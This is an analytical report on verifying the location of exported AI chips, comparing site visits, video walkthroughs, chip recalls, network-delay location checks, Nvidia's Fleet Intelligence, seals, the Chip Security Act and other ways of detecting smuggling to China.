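Sending people to every site is slow and expensive, so Avellar considers two ways to inspect by video. Inspectors can use fixed cameras installed in the data centre, or an employee can carry a camera around while an auditor gives directions. The second method avoids installing anything. Avellar rates the effectiveness of site visits as high and that of both video methods as medium.

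| Method | Cost | Access the host gives | Exposure to staged hardware | Exposure to false video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Highest, mostly travel and staff time | Entry to the building | High if inspectors only look, low if they run tests | None |
| Fixed cameras | Installation, then little for each check | Entry for installation, then a continuing view | Can record the staging, but can't test a machine | Yes |
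| Directed walkthrough | Lowest to set up | A live tour | Higher than a visit, because the host's staff do the tests | Yes |

Fixed cameras have precedents in arms control. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at stands for testing missile engines. These cameras were meant to monitor a place continuously. In a live video tour, an auditor makes requests as the tour proceeds, so success with one method is little evidence that the other would work.

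False video is a serious problem for both methods. Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so a host could replace the live feed with a synthetic one of a full data hall. Avellar proposes that the auditor control an encrypted stream and make unpredictable requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code or go to a particular rack. The camera should have a cryptographic certificate in its hardware to prove which device is filming, and it should sign the time and location into the video. Each fixed camera should also be in view of another, which would record anyone interfering with it.

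These measures would make footage harder to fake, but suitable cameras are hard to buy. The IAEA's are not on sale. Avellar identified a commercial Axis model that supports digital certificates, but could not confirm that it records location or time as the scheme requires. Location data may also be unreliable indoors, where satellite signals are weak, so a walkthrough could begin in the street, with the building and its surroundings in view, and continue to the racks without a break.

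None of this protects against replicas, because an authenticated camera can send a genuine picture of a fake server. During a video walkthrough, the auditor should therefore ask for the same tests as on a visit, including opening a machine and shutting down a rack, but has to rely on the host's employee to carry them out and on the host's meter to show the result. Working racks are so loud that the employee may need written instructions, and a small label deep in a cabinet may be impossible to read on video.

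Unlike an inspector's visit, fixed cameras also record the preceding days. In the Super Micro case, the most damaging public images came from surveillance cameras at the warehouse. An auditor with access to that feed might have spotted the replicas before anyone from the Commerce Department arrived. But somebody has to watch the feed, and a company can stage equipment in a room without cameras.

Video walkthroughs are a sensible way to follow up a small discrepancy at a site that inspectors have already visited, but they are a poor substitute for a first in-person visit to a warehouse full of boxes, where inspectors most need to handle the equipment.

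### Recalling a chip

BIS could also ask the owner to send hardware in. In a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from a registry and tell the owner to deliver that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check it against the records and send it back. If the chip was late, missing or showed signs of tampering, BIS would investigate or inspect the site. CNAS described this idea in 2023, and Avellar rates its effectiveness as high, although nobody currently uses it for export controls.

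The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it is limited evidence by itself because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar therefore suggests that owners use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, which would record where it collected the parcel.

Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar would begin in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

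Avellar argues that returning chips for inspection would add only a little to the work of data centres, which already know how to swap a chip. The evidence for this low burden is that the supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year, or roughly five. BIS could also lend owners a replacement while the original is away.

The burden on owners depends on how many chips BIS recalls. CNAS's example of about 460 checks a year across a million exported chips would recall 0.046% of them, a tenth of the number that owners already replace, which seems a very modest burden. But an inspector auditing a single 7,200-GPU data centre who wanted 95% confidence that it had not lost 72 GPUs would have to recall 292 of them, about nine times as many as the site would normally replace in a year.

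The comparison with repairs is also imperfect because a recalled GPU, unlike a failed one, may be in the middle of a job and could come back damaged.

### Recalling part of a liquid-cooled rack

Recalling individual chips for inspection is harder with a GB200 NVL72 rack than with an ordinary server. A technician can pull a single card out of an ordinary server and ship it in a padded box. Reaching a two-GPU board in an NVL72 means opening the compute tray and dealing with the cooling plates. Sending the whole 29 kg tray, with its four GPUs, would be simpler.

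Removing the tray should be manageable. If GB200 GPUs fail about as often as the ones in the study, which is only a guess, technicians at the 7,200-GPU site would replace GPUs in a tray roughly every 11 days. An owner who follows Lenovo's advice on spares would have another tray ready to install. The owner would probably want to remove the storage drives before sending the tray to an embassy, since the drives might contain customers' data. Couriers carry parcels heavier than a tray, so 48 hours could be enough.

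Testing the tray once it arrives is the larger problem. An embassy could test a returned card in an ordinary computer, but running a tray's GPUs requires a 50-volt supply and coolant. Without them, staff could only look inside and read the labels, which is close to the check that the Super Micro replicas were allegedly built to pass. BIS could equip one test bench in each region, or it could send trays to a server builder's repair centre, which presumably has a compatible rack, though someone independent would have to watch the test.

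A returned tray also shows only that its four GPUs were probably in the country, not that they came from the declared cabinet or that the other 17 trays are still there. Recalling more trays would quickly become disruptive, and an inspector could learn more by visiting the site. For example, if BIS recalled one tray from each of 100 racks to test whether they were all in the country, 400 GPUs would be out of use and the parcels would weigh nearly three tonnes.

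Recalling hardware for inspection is better suited to spare trays, which are already boxed in the storeroom and can be sent away without interrupting anyone's work. For trays installed in racks, it makes more sense for an inspector to visit the site.

### How many inspections are possible

BIS makes roughly 1,500 checks a year across all the goods it controls. At Grunewald's figure of 840 site visits a year per million AI chips, one million chips would use more than half of that capacity, and two million would need 1,680 visits, which exceeds it.

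The agency may soon be able to do more. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that Congress has approved an extra $44 million for it and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027, the administration has requested $450 million and funding for 1,077 posts, about twice the present export-control staff. If the number of checks also doubled, the two million chips would still take up more than half of them. Avellar expects BIS to be short of resources even if it receives the full request, and also blames the agency's outdated technology.

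The main argument for accredited private auditors is that the number of inspections could grow with the number of chips, because importers would pay for the inspections under Grunewald's proposal. An auditor could also gain access through the sales contract, without an American official having to ask a foreign government for permission. Auditors would need to see export filings, and Avellar suggests that BIS share them through a secure platform.

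An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to go easy on it. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor at Company-1 makes this a practical concern. Banks and factories have the same problem with their auditors, and one partial solution is to stop companies from choosing their own. BIS could assign auditors at random, keep the importer's fee in a common fund, and remove the accreditation of any firm that signed for equipment without testing it.

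Government inspections would need such rules too. Super Micro's auditors in August and the Commerce Department's officer in December allegedly faced the same replicas, and in both cases the result depended on whether someone switched a server on. BIS could require that test in every inspection and repeat a random tenth of the private audits itself. At 840 audits a year, that would mean 84 government visits, equal to less than 6% of the number of checks BIS makes now.

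## Checking between visits: chip identity, network delay, fleet software, seals and cameras

An inspection shows only what is at a site on the day of the visit. If an inspector counts 100 racks in March and returns in September, the owner has had six months to move some of them without anyone outside the company noticing.

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that smugglers had taken advantage of this. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), unnamed sources said that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres in countries where the chips were legal, waited for server companies to inspect them, then dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek allegedly used the chips to develop a new model. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia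 chips for AI training* adds that dealers allegedly got the hardware through customs under false pretences and reassembled the servers in China.

Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" and received no tips about them. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursues any tip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

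The public evidence for the allegation is thin, since the sources and countries are unnamed. But the scheme would make financial sense. At the prices the *Financial Times* reported in 2026, a DGX B300 costs about $700,000 more in China than in the United States. On 100 servers the difference would be $70 million, which should easily cover a few months' rent on a data hall. The scheme would also defeat a very careful inspector, because the servers being tested would be real and working. In the Super Micro case, the alleged replicas would have failed if someone had tried to switch them on.

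The same sources said that smugglers preferred eight-GPU servers to the GB200 NVL72 because the smaller servers are easier to move covertly. A hall of NVL72s would take longer to empty, because workers would have to drain the coolant and either move two-ton cabinets or take out the trays. That would give anyone monitoring the site more time to react.

Inspection visits alone don't provide what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, which is assurance that nothing has moved since the last inspection. With that assurance, an inspector in September can rely on most of a count made in March instead of starting again. For AI hardware, it could come from the chips themselves, which can respond to checks over a network, or from seals and cameras around them.

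### How a chip proves its identity

The network checks rely on attestation, which works in four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a record of a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the secret key can produce one.
2. The verifier sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
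4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, then looks up that key in the maker's records to confirm that it belongs to a genuine chip and to find out which one.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise an owner could record a chip's reply, sell the chip and play back the recording at a later check.

If nobody has extracted the key, a valid reply proves that a chip with that key was running and reachable when the verifier sent the number. It does not show who owns the chip, what it is computing or where it is.

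If 72 GPUs all reply correctly, the verifier knows that 72 genuine GPUs are switched on, but their 18 trays could be in 18 different buildings. To show that they form one rack, the verifier also needs the builder's record of which GPUs went into the cabinet, updated for repairs, and evidence that those GPUs are connected to one another now. Traffic between them at full NVLink speed would be good evidence, but the measurement has to be trustworthy. Each GPU could, for example, sign a list of the GPUs it is connected to, along with the random number, so that the owner's software could not invent the list.

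Even that would only show that the 72 GPUs share a cabinet, not where that cabinet is. An inspector on site can switch off a rack and see which GPUs stop responding, but a remote verifier needs some other way to connect the replies to a place.

### Timing the reply

Delay-based location verification checks where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) points out.

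Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so each millisecond of round trip corresponds to at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company declares a site in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 40 km from a landmark server in Singapore. The fastest possible round trip over fibre is 0.4 milliseconds, but cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the measured time might be 2 milliseconds. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The island of Hainan, the closest large part of China to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so the minimum from there is 20 milliseconds.

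| Round trip to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | It could be in Johor; it can't be in China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It could be in Johor; it can't be in China |
| 22 ms | 2,200 km | It could be in Johor or Hainan, but not in Shenzhen |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Johor, Hainan or Shenzhen |
| No reply | No limit | It may be off, disconnected or gone |

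A fast reply is much more informative than a slow one, because network congestion can easily delay a signal from Johor to 30 milliseconds, but no signal from Shenzhen can arrive in 2. A slow reply is therefore a reason to try again, and then to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chip has moved. A cautious verifier might allow for signals that travel through air, at about 300 km per millisecond. A 2-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 300 km, which still rules out China.

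The chip also needs time to produce its signature. If this took 5 milliseconds, the reply from Johor would take 7 milliseconds, and the verifier could only conclude that the chip was within 700 km of the server. That would be good enough with a server in Singapore. But if the nearest server were 1,500 km from the site, the round trip would take at least 20 milliseconds, and the verifier could no longer rule out that the chip was 2,000 km from the server. Avellar recommends dense networks of landmark servers near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

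Response times are easier to interpret in a rack. If 71 GPUs answer in 2 milliseconds and one takes 30, but the slow one is still exchanging data with the others over NVLink, the delay is almost certainly due to a network fault. An eight-GPU server has only seven other GPUs to compare with the slow one, and a standalone card has none.

The method is too coarse to identify a building. A circle of 200 km around Singapore includes all of Singapore, most of Johor and part of Indonesia. If the owner moved ten racks 20 km to a Chinese company's local subsidiary, the reply times would hardly change, even though the move could well be diversion.

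### Prototype, cost and blind spots

A prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100. Avellar calls it rudimentary, and according to Transformer it used ordinary servers rented from Google as its landmarks. So a chip Nvidia was already selling can give a signed, timed reply, and the landmarks don't have to be special equipment. The prototype is weaker evidence of how the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips, some owned by people with a strong reason to defeat it.

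Avellar estimates that developing the firmware, the low-level software on the chip, would cost under $1 million. Landmark servers would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a summary by IAPS, the think tank that also published Avellar's work, puts the cost of setting up a scheme and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million. That can't include a new network of this size, since 100 servers would cost $2.5 million in the first year.

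Even the highest of these figures, $12.5 million a year, is only $12.50 per chip per year across a million exported chips, while each GPU in a DGX B300 costs about $50,000.

Following up the results could cost far more than running the servers. If one chip in a thousand gave a suspicious result each month that nobody could explain remotely, a million chips would produce 1,000 leads a month, far more than BIS could check at its present rate. Grouping the results by rack would help a lot, because 72 unresponsive GPUs in one rack would count as one lead.

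The method works only on chips that are running and connected, so it can't detect diversion between export and installation, including much of the smuggling that prosecutors have described. The servers that a logistics company allegedly repacked for China in the Super Micro case would never have responded to a landmark server, and boxed spare trays wouldn't either. Setting a deadline for the first response would reduce this problem. If a rack left the factory in January and none of its GPUs had responded by June, someone could ask to see it.

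In a case like the one The Information described, the chips would reply normally until somebody unplugged them. The buyer in China could then keep them from contacting the landmark servers, so the verifier would probably never see a reply from China. But hundreds of GPUs would stop replying at the same time, perhaps before they left the country.

GPUs often stop responding for innocent reasons, and 72 unresponsive GPUs scattered across a site are most likely under repair. But if all 72 are in one cabinet and stay unresponsive for a week, the verifier should ask the owner to show the rack.

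People who control network routes or landmark servers may also be able to distort the measured times. A good result is therefore strong evidence only if the verifier trusts the servers and has some independent check on the site.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the methods' strengths and weaknesses in more detail, using verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability as criteria. It favours network timing combined with physical inspections to investigate leads, and rates timing as more robust than video inspections or having owners mail chips in. The report predicts that this system would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but says the shortcomings have received too little attention.

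That is reasonable, because timing can quickly clear most of the chips that are where they should be, leaving inspectors free to visit the rest. CSET also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. Tracking would then not depend on a reseller who has sold a rack and no longer cares where it is.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

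Nvidia already has software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence. In a press release on 30 November 2026, Nvidia described it as a secure tool that customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The software combines data from the servers with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Avellar says that Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays.

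The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners. In the press release three weeks later, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning newer cloud companies outside the US that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after shipment.

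*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free, so a provider can't easily object to its price. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about as many as 14 sites with 100 NVL72 racks each would hold, but fewer than the roughly 157,000 chips that Epoch AI counts as allegedly diverted.

The first owners to volunteer were probably not diverting chips, so the new requirement should be much more useful than the voluntary scheme. It will still be hard to enforce on a company that bought its racks from a reseller and has no direct contract with Nvidia.

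The strongest Fleet Intelligence report would contain a signature from each chip and a response time measured by a server that the owner doesn't control. A temperature or power reading is weaker evidence because it may have passed through software that the owner could change. An auditor who receives a report for 7,200 GPUs should ask how many signed a fresh number, how quickly each one answered and how many didn't respond.

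Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers. If it reported diversion, it could lose a large buyer and face questions about the original sale. To avoid this conflict, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. Nvidia could still supply the firmware and the public keys. Huang told the Senate committee in December that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the government, and an outside operator would be a good test of that commitment.

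### Privacy, security and the "backdoor" objection

Chinese officials raised questions in 2025 about the security of Nvidia's chips, following proposals in Congress to track them. Nvidia responded that its chips had no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer defends location checks, arguing that they require neither and don't reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data it is processing.

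This reply is persuasive for the basic check, in which the chip signs a random number and the server measures the delay. The verifier learns that a particular GPU is on and within a few hundred kilometres of the server, which is much less than it would learn from the street address on a licence application or from an inspector's visit. Fleet software that collects other data could reveal more, such as how busy a company's machines are, so a customer has a better reason to object to it.

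The security concern is harder to dismiss because the customer has to install firmware that answers an outside server and trust that it does nothing else. Avellar's design limits the location software's interface with the rest of the chip, which reduces the damage if somebody finds a flaw. Letting customers or independent experts examine the code would also help.

A kill switch would be more effective against smuggling than reporting alone. A smuggler can keep a diverted chip disconnected from the landmark servers, but a chip that stopped working without regular approval would be nearly useless to them. But a kill switch would also put honest customers at serious risk, because a hacker, a technical failure or a political dispute could shut down their data centres. A system that only reports would carry much less risk.

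Nvidia worries that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy from a competitor such as China's Huawei. In 2025 Transformer described Huawei's products as far behind in quality and scale, which limits how many customers could switch. Some still might, particularly governments that don't want an American company to know which of their machines are running.

The industry has also questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the requirements, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT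 Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia has since announced that its own tool verifies location for more than 100,000 GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with a claim that verifying location is infeasible, at least for Nvidia. The association also represents other companies, some of which may need more work to do the same.

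The disagreement over timing is similar. Critics said that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, while IAPS estimated that a location system could be ready in as little as six months. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. If so, the longer estimate applies mainly to chips without one.

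### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras can cover hardware that is switched off. A seal is a numbered tag, wire or label that nobody can remove without leaving evidence. It does little to stop someone from opening a cabinet, but an inspector who finds it intact knows that nobody has. The inspector has to apply it right after checking the contents, because otherwise someone could remove them before the cabinet is sealed.

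Racks suit seals well. An inspector could cover 7,200 GPUs by sealing the front and back doors of 100 cabinets, which would take 200 seals. The same number of GPUs in eight-GPU servers would need at least 900 seals, one for each server. A loose card is too small to seal usefully while it is working, so the inspector would have to seal the server around it, or its box if it is in storage.

Repairs complicate the use of seals. At the failure rate in the supercomputing study, technicians at this site would replace about 16 GPUs in six months. If the seals were on the cabinet doors, those repairs could break the seals on 16 racks, and the inspector would have to recheck all 1,152 GPUs inside. Sealing each compute tray to the frame would reduce that to 16 trays and 64 GPUs, but someone would have to apply 1,800 seals. Other repairs would increase the number of GPUs to recheck in both cases.

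Either arrangement would take much less work than checking 100 racks from scratch again. The inspector would also test a random sample of the intact seals, in case someone had copied one. A sensible compromise might be to seal the trays in new or suspicious installations and only the cabinet doors elsewhere.

Seals also make the network checks more useful. If a rack stops responding and its seals are unbroken, the GPUs are probably still inside and switched off. The owner could show the seals in a short video walkthrough, so an inspector might not need to travel.

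Crated racks and boxed spare trays are even better candidates for seals, because nobody has a reason to open them until installation. The builder could seal a crate at the factory and send the seal's number to the inspector, who would check it on arrival. That would partly cover the period when chips can't reply. But tracking devices are better for locating crates, because a seal doesn't show where a crate is. A crate bound for Johor could be diverted to Shanghai with its seal intact, and nobody would know until someone looked for it in Johor.

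Cameras can reveal a removal as it happens. They are most useful at the exits and the loading dock, where a two-ton cabinet on a pallet truck is hard to miss. A compute tray is about the size of a large suitcase and should be visible too, but a box containing a diverted tray looks much like a box containing a broken one. Someone could carry out a single card in an ordinary bag. Continuous video therefore protects racks much better than it protects loose chips.

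Avellar suggests borrowing another nuclear technique, the laser curtain, which combines cameras with laser scanners to create a virtual boundary around guarded items. Anyone faking the video would also have to fake the scanner data. In a working data hall, technicians would cross the boundary every day and most alarms would be false. The curtain should work much better around crated racks that nobody expects to touch for months.

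The owner has to agree to all of this, and in a shared data centre the cameras might also record other tenants' equipment. Somebody has to watch the footage or at least respond to alarms, because a recording that nobody looks at until the next inspection will show how the racks left but won't help to stop them. Even so, a recording might have shown which freight company collected the servers in the alleged dismantling scheme.

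### The Chip Security Act

The US government doesn't yet require exporters or owners to use any of these methods routinely. The Chip Security Act would require some of them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Foster introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the House bill in March 2026.

In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The last approval needed in the Senate was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

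The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill is not yet law, but its prospects are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

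The requirement became looser as the bill moved through Congress. The original version would have required chips to have location verification mechanisms within 180 days. The March 2026 version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Negotiators may have changed this wording since.

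A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America lists the options as inspections of facilities, attestations by companies and location signals from the chips. A company's attestation is a signed statement that the hardware is where it should be, which is different from the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs. The Commerce Department decides which options to use, and its decision will largely determine whether the law achieves anything, because a signed statement would add little to the promises that buyers already make, while timed replies from every running chip would be a major change.

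Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version for its long deadlines and for allowing "periodic on-site audits or inventories" without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which might let an owner prepare. Rehman has no legal background and describes the post as lightly researched, but the second criticism is right about inspections, and the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its regulations. Regular timing does much less harm with network checks, because if chips have to answer every hour, an owner can't ship a rack to China and bring it back between replies.

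The March text also leaves open whether an inventory has to count cabinets, trays or GPUs. The Commerce Department should ask for all three, with the GPU identities grouped by cabinet so that an inspector could use them.

Hardware that is already abroad may be the largest gap. The March version applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. On a plain reading, a rack that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same owner would not need a security mechanism. The requirement would apply if the owner resold the rack or sent it to another country, but a smuggler would not report the sale. Nvidia could cover many of these older racks by extending its Fleet Intelligence requirement to hardware already installed.

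## Looking for diverted hardware outside the declared sites

Neither site inspections nor network checks are likely to find hardware in a building that the owner did not declare. To find such a building, investigators have to start with evidence from outside the declared sites, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq.

### The programme that inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA visited the declared parts of Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year. Thorne, who led one of the later inspection teams there, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these parts occupied little more than a quarter of the site.

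After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors in. The first team arrived in May 1991 and soon located most of the material the IAEA already knew about, including fuel the Iraqis had buried on farmland during the bombing. But in July, under the threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq admitted that it had nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported and a programme to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets.

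The earlier inspectors had checked what Iraq listed. For two decades the IAEA had in practice judged each declared facility separately, although its agreements already allowed it to ask whether a country had declared everything. After 1991 it began to assess a country's nuclear programme as a whole, using all the information it could get. In 1997 it also approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

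Much of the evidence in Iraq came from outside the inspections. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first inspection team had left. The discs turned out to be magnets for the enrichment programme. Iraq also released considerably more information after an insider, the senior general Hussein Kamel, left the country in August 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

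AI chips should be easier to account for than uranium. Iraq could extract some uranium from its own phosphate ore, but every Nvidia chip comes from a manufacturer that knows how many it sold. A verifier can start with that total and subtract the chips whose location is known.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner but placed only about 3 million, 15% of the total, in a known building, which leaves about 17 million unlocated. It looked only for large sites and used public information, so a government could probably do much better.

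### Records, informants and trackers

Customs and trade data may give the first sign that a company has more hardware than it has declared. Grunewald notes that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. An investigator can compare such a total with the number of GPUs at a company's declared sites before visiting any of them.

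Trade data mostly show servers, because chips usually ship inside them. A complete rack should be even easier to spot than a server if the shipper describes it honestly, since at Megaspeed's average of about $34,000 per chip, its 72 GPUs would make it a single item worth $2.4 million. A few loose cards are much easier to miss among ordinary computer parts.

Chinese tenders and purchase records are better for finding those small quantities. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October from a little-known Chinese company for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. Neither the university nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

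Baptista's review of 26 procurement and corporate records also found three H100s at Shenzhen University and a server with one H100 at Wuhan University of Technology. Chinese law requires public buyers to check, before signing a contract, that the supplier can deliver, so these records are better evidence that the chips exist than a dealer's advertisement.

The two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical are weaker evidence of smuggling because they may have entered China under a licence before someone sold them to a barred buyer. That would still be diversion, but investigators would need to look for a Chinese reseller instead of a smuggling route. The H100s are harder to explain innocently because the United States bans their export to China.

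Lenders' records tend to reveal servers and whole racks, since a single card is worth too little to secure a large loan. The GB300 rack in Shanghai was found this way. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on another case, involving 32 Super Micro servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. With eight GPUs each, they would hold 256 B300s.

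According to the documents, the servers' owner is a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) against the servers and a contract to rent them to Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. Nvidia and Super Micro say they don't do business with the firms involved. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US licence.

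Moonshot no longer appeared in the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. An investigator who finds a filing like this should save a copy before contacting anyone named in it.

Resale listings mostly offer cards and eight-GPU servers, such as the B200 systems on sale in Anhui. Prices across the market are more informative than any single listing. According to the Qingyang documents, Moonshot's rent is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is 350% above the US rate. Few customers would pay that if smuggled servers were plentiful. A sharp fall in the premium would be reason to suspect that more hardware was getting through, though weaker demand or newly licensed chips could also lower it.

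Informants can describe a whole scheme. Two people told The Information about an intermediary's 240,000 chips and put their value at $7.5 billion or more, according to Grunewald. That is about $31,000 per chip, close to Megaspeed's average, so at least the price is plausible. But an investigator can't work out which building to visit from a total like this, so a freight agent or electrician who knew one address might be more useful. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of verification.

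US authorities have also reportedly hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might send to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: 'We don't install secret tracking devices in our products'* relays a 2025 Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that investigators put trackers in shipping containers, server packaging and sometimes the equipment itself. Some sources had seen images of people removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. The agencies did not comment, and Nvidia denied installing any itself.

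A tracker can lead investigators to an undeclared address while the chips are still in transit and can't respond to a network check. It follows a crate, a server or a rack, but may stay behind if someone repacks the contents, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Smugglers also know about trackers. According to court documents from another case, a suspect told others to check for one. Investigators usually need a court order, so they have to suspect a shipment before it leaves.

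These leads are more useful when investigators combine them, as the IAEA began to do after Iraq. One of the simplest ways is to compare the hardware a company has bought with the electricity it could use.

### The power test

Grunewald applies this test to the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, which a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received. His estimate that they would need over 100 megawatts is striking because the whole of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. He doesn't set out the steps, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct:

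power needed = (total spending ÷ price per server) × power per server × allowance for cooling

The Chinese company Sharetronic disclosed invoices for 308 Super Micro and Dell servers totaling about $92 million, or $299,000 each, according to Particle.news' *Shenzhen AI Firm Discloses $92 Million in Servers With Banned Nvidia Chips*. Sharetronic says it bought them through legal channels, while Super Micro and Dell say they have no record of selling to it. At $299,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 8,400 servers, with 67,000 GPUs.

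A rack of air-cooled H100s uses about 40 kilowatts. If it holds four servers, each uses 10 kilowatts, and 8,400 servers use 84 megawatts. Assuming cooling and electrical losses add 30%, the total is 109 megawatts.

The table repeats the calculation with Megaspeed's average import price and then with newer Blackwell servers. The Blackwell row is based on the American price of a DGX B300 and the assumption that each GPU needs as much power as one in a GB200 rack.

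| Assumed server | Number bought | Power for the servers | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $299,000, 10 kW | 8,400 | 84 MW | 109 MW |
| $271,000, 10 kW | 9,200 | 92 MW | 120 MW |
| $400,000, 13.3 kW | 6,250 | 83 MW | 108 MW |

The choice of chip makes little difference, because newer servers cost more but also use more power. Grunewald's figure of over 100 megawatts therefore looks reasonable if all the servers are running.

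That condition is the main weakness of the test. Boxed servers need no power, and the deliveries took place over two years, so some of the servers could have been waiting for a building. OBON could also have installed some in another country. If Thailand has between 300 and 500 megawatts, 109 megawatts would be 22% to 36% of the total. For a little-known firm to use that much would be extraordinary, particularly when other customers already occupy much of the space, but it is physically possible.

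*Pegatron unit ASRock Rack wins order to supply 587 GPU servers* (Jing, 2026) reports an order for 587 B200 servers for a data centre near Bangkok. The supplier, the owner, the location and the nationality of the intended customers are all public. On the Blackwell assumptions above, the servers would need about 10 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power OBON's servers would need.

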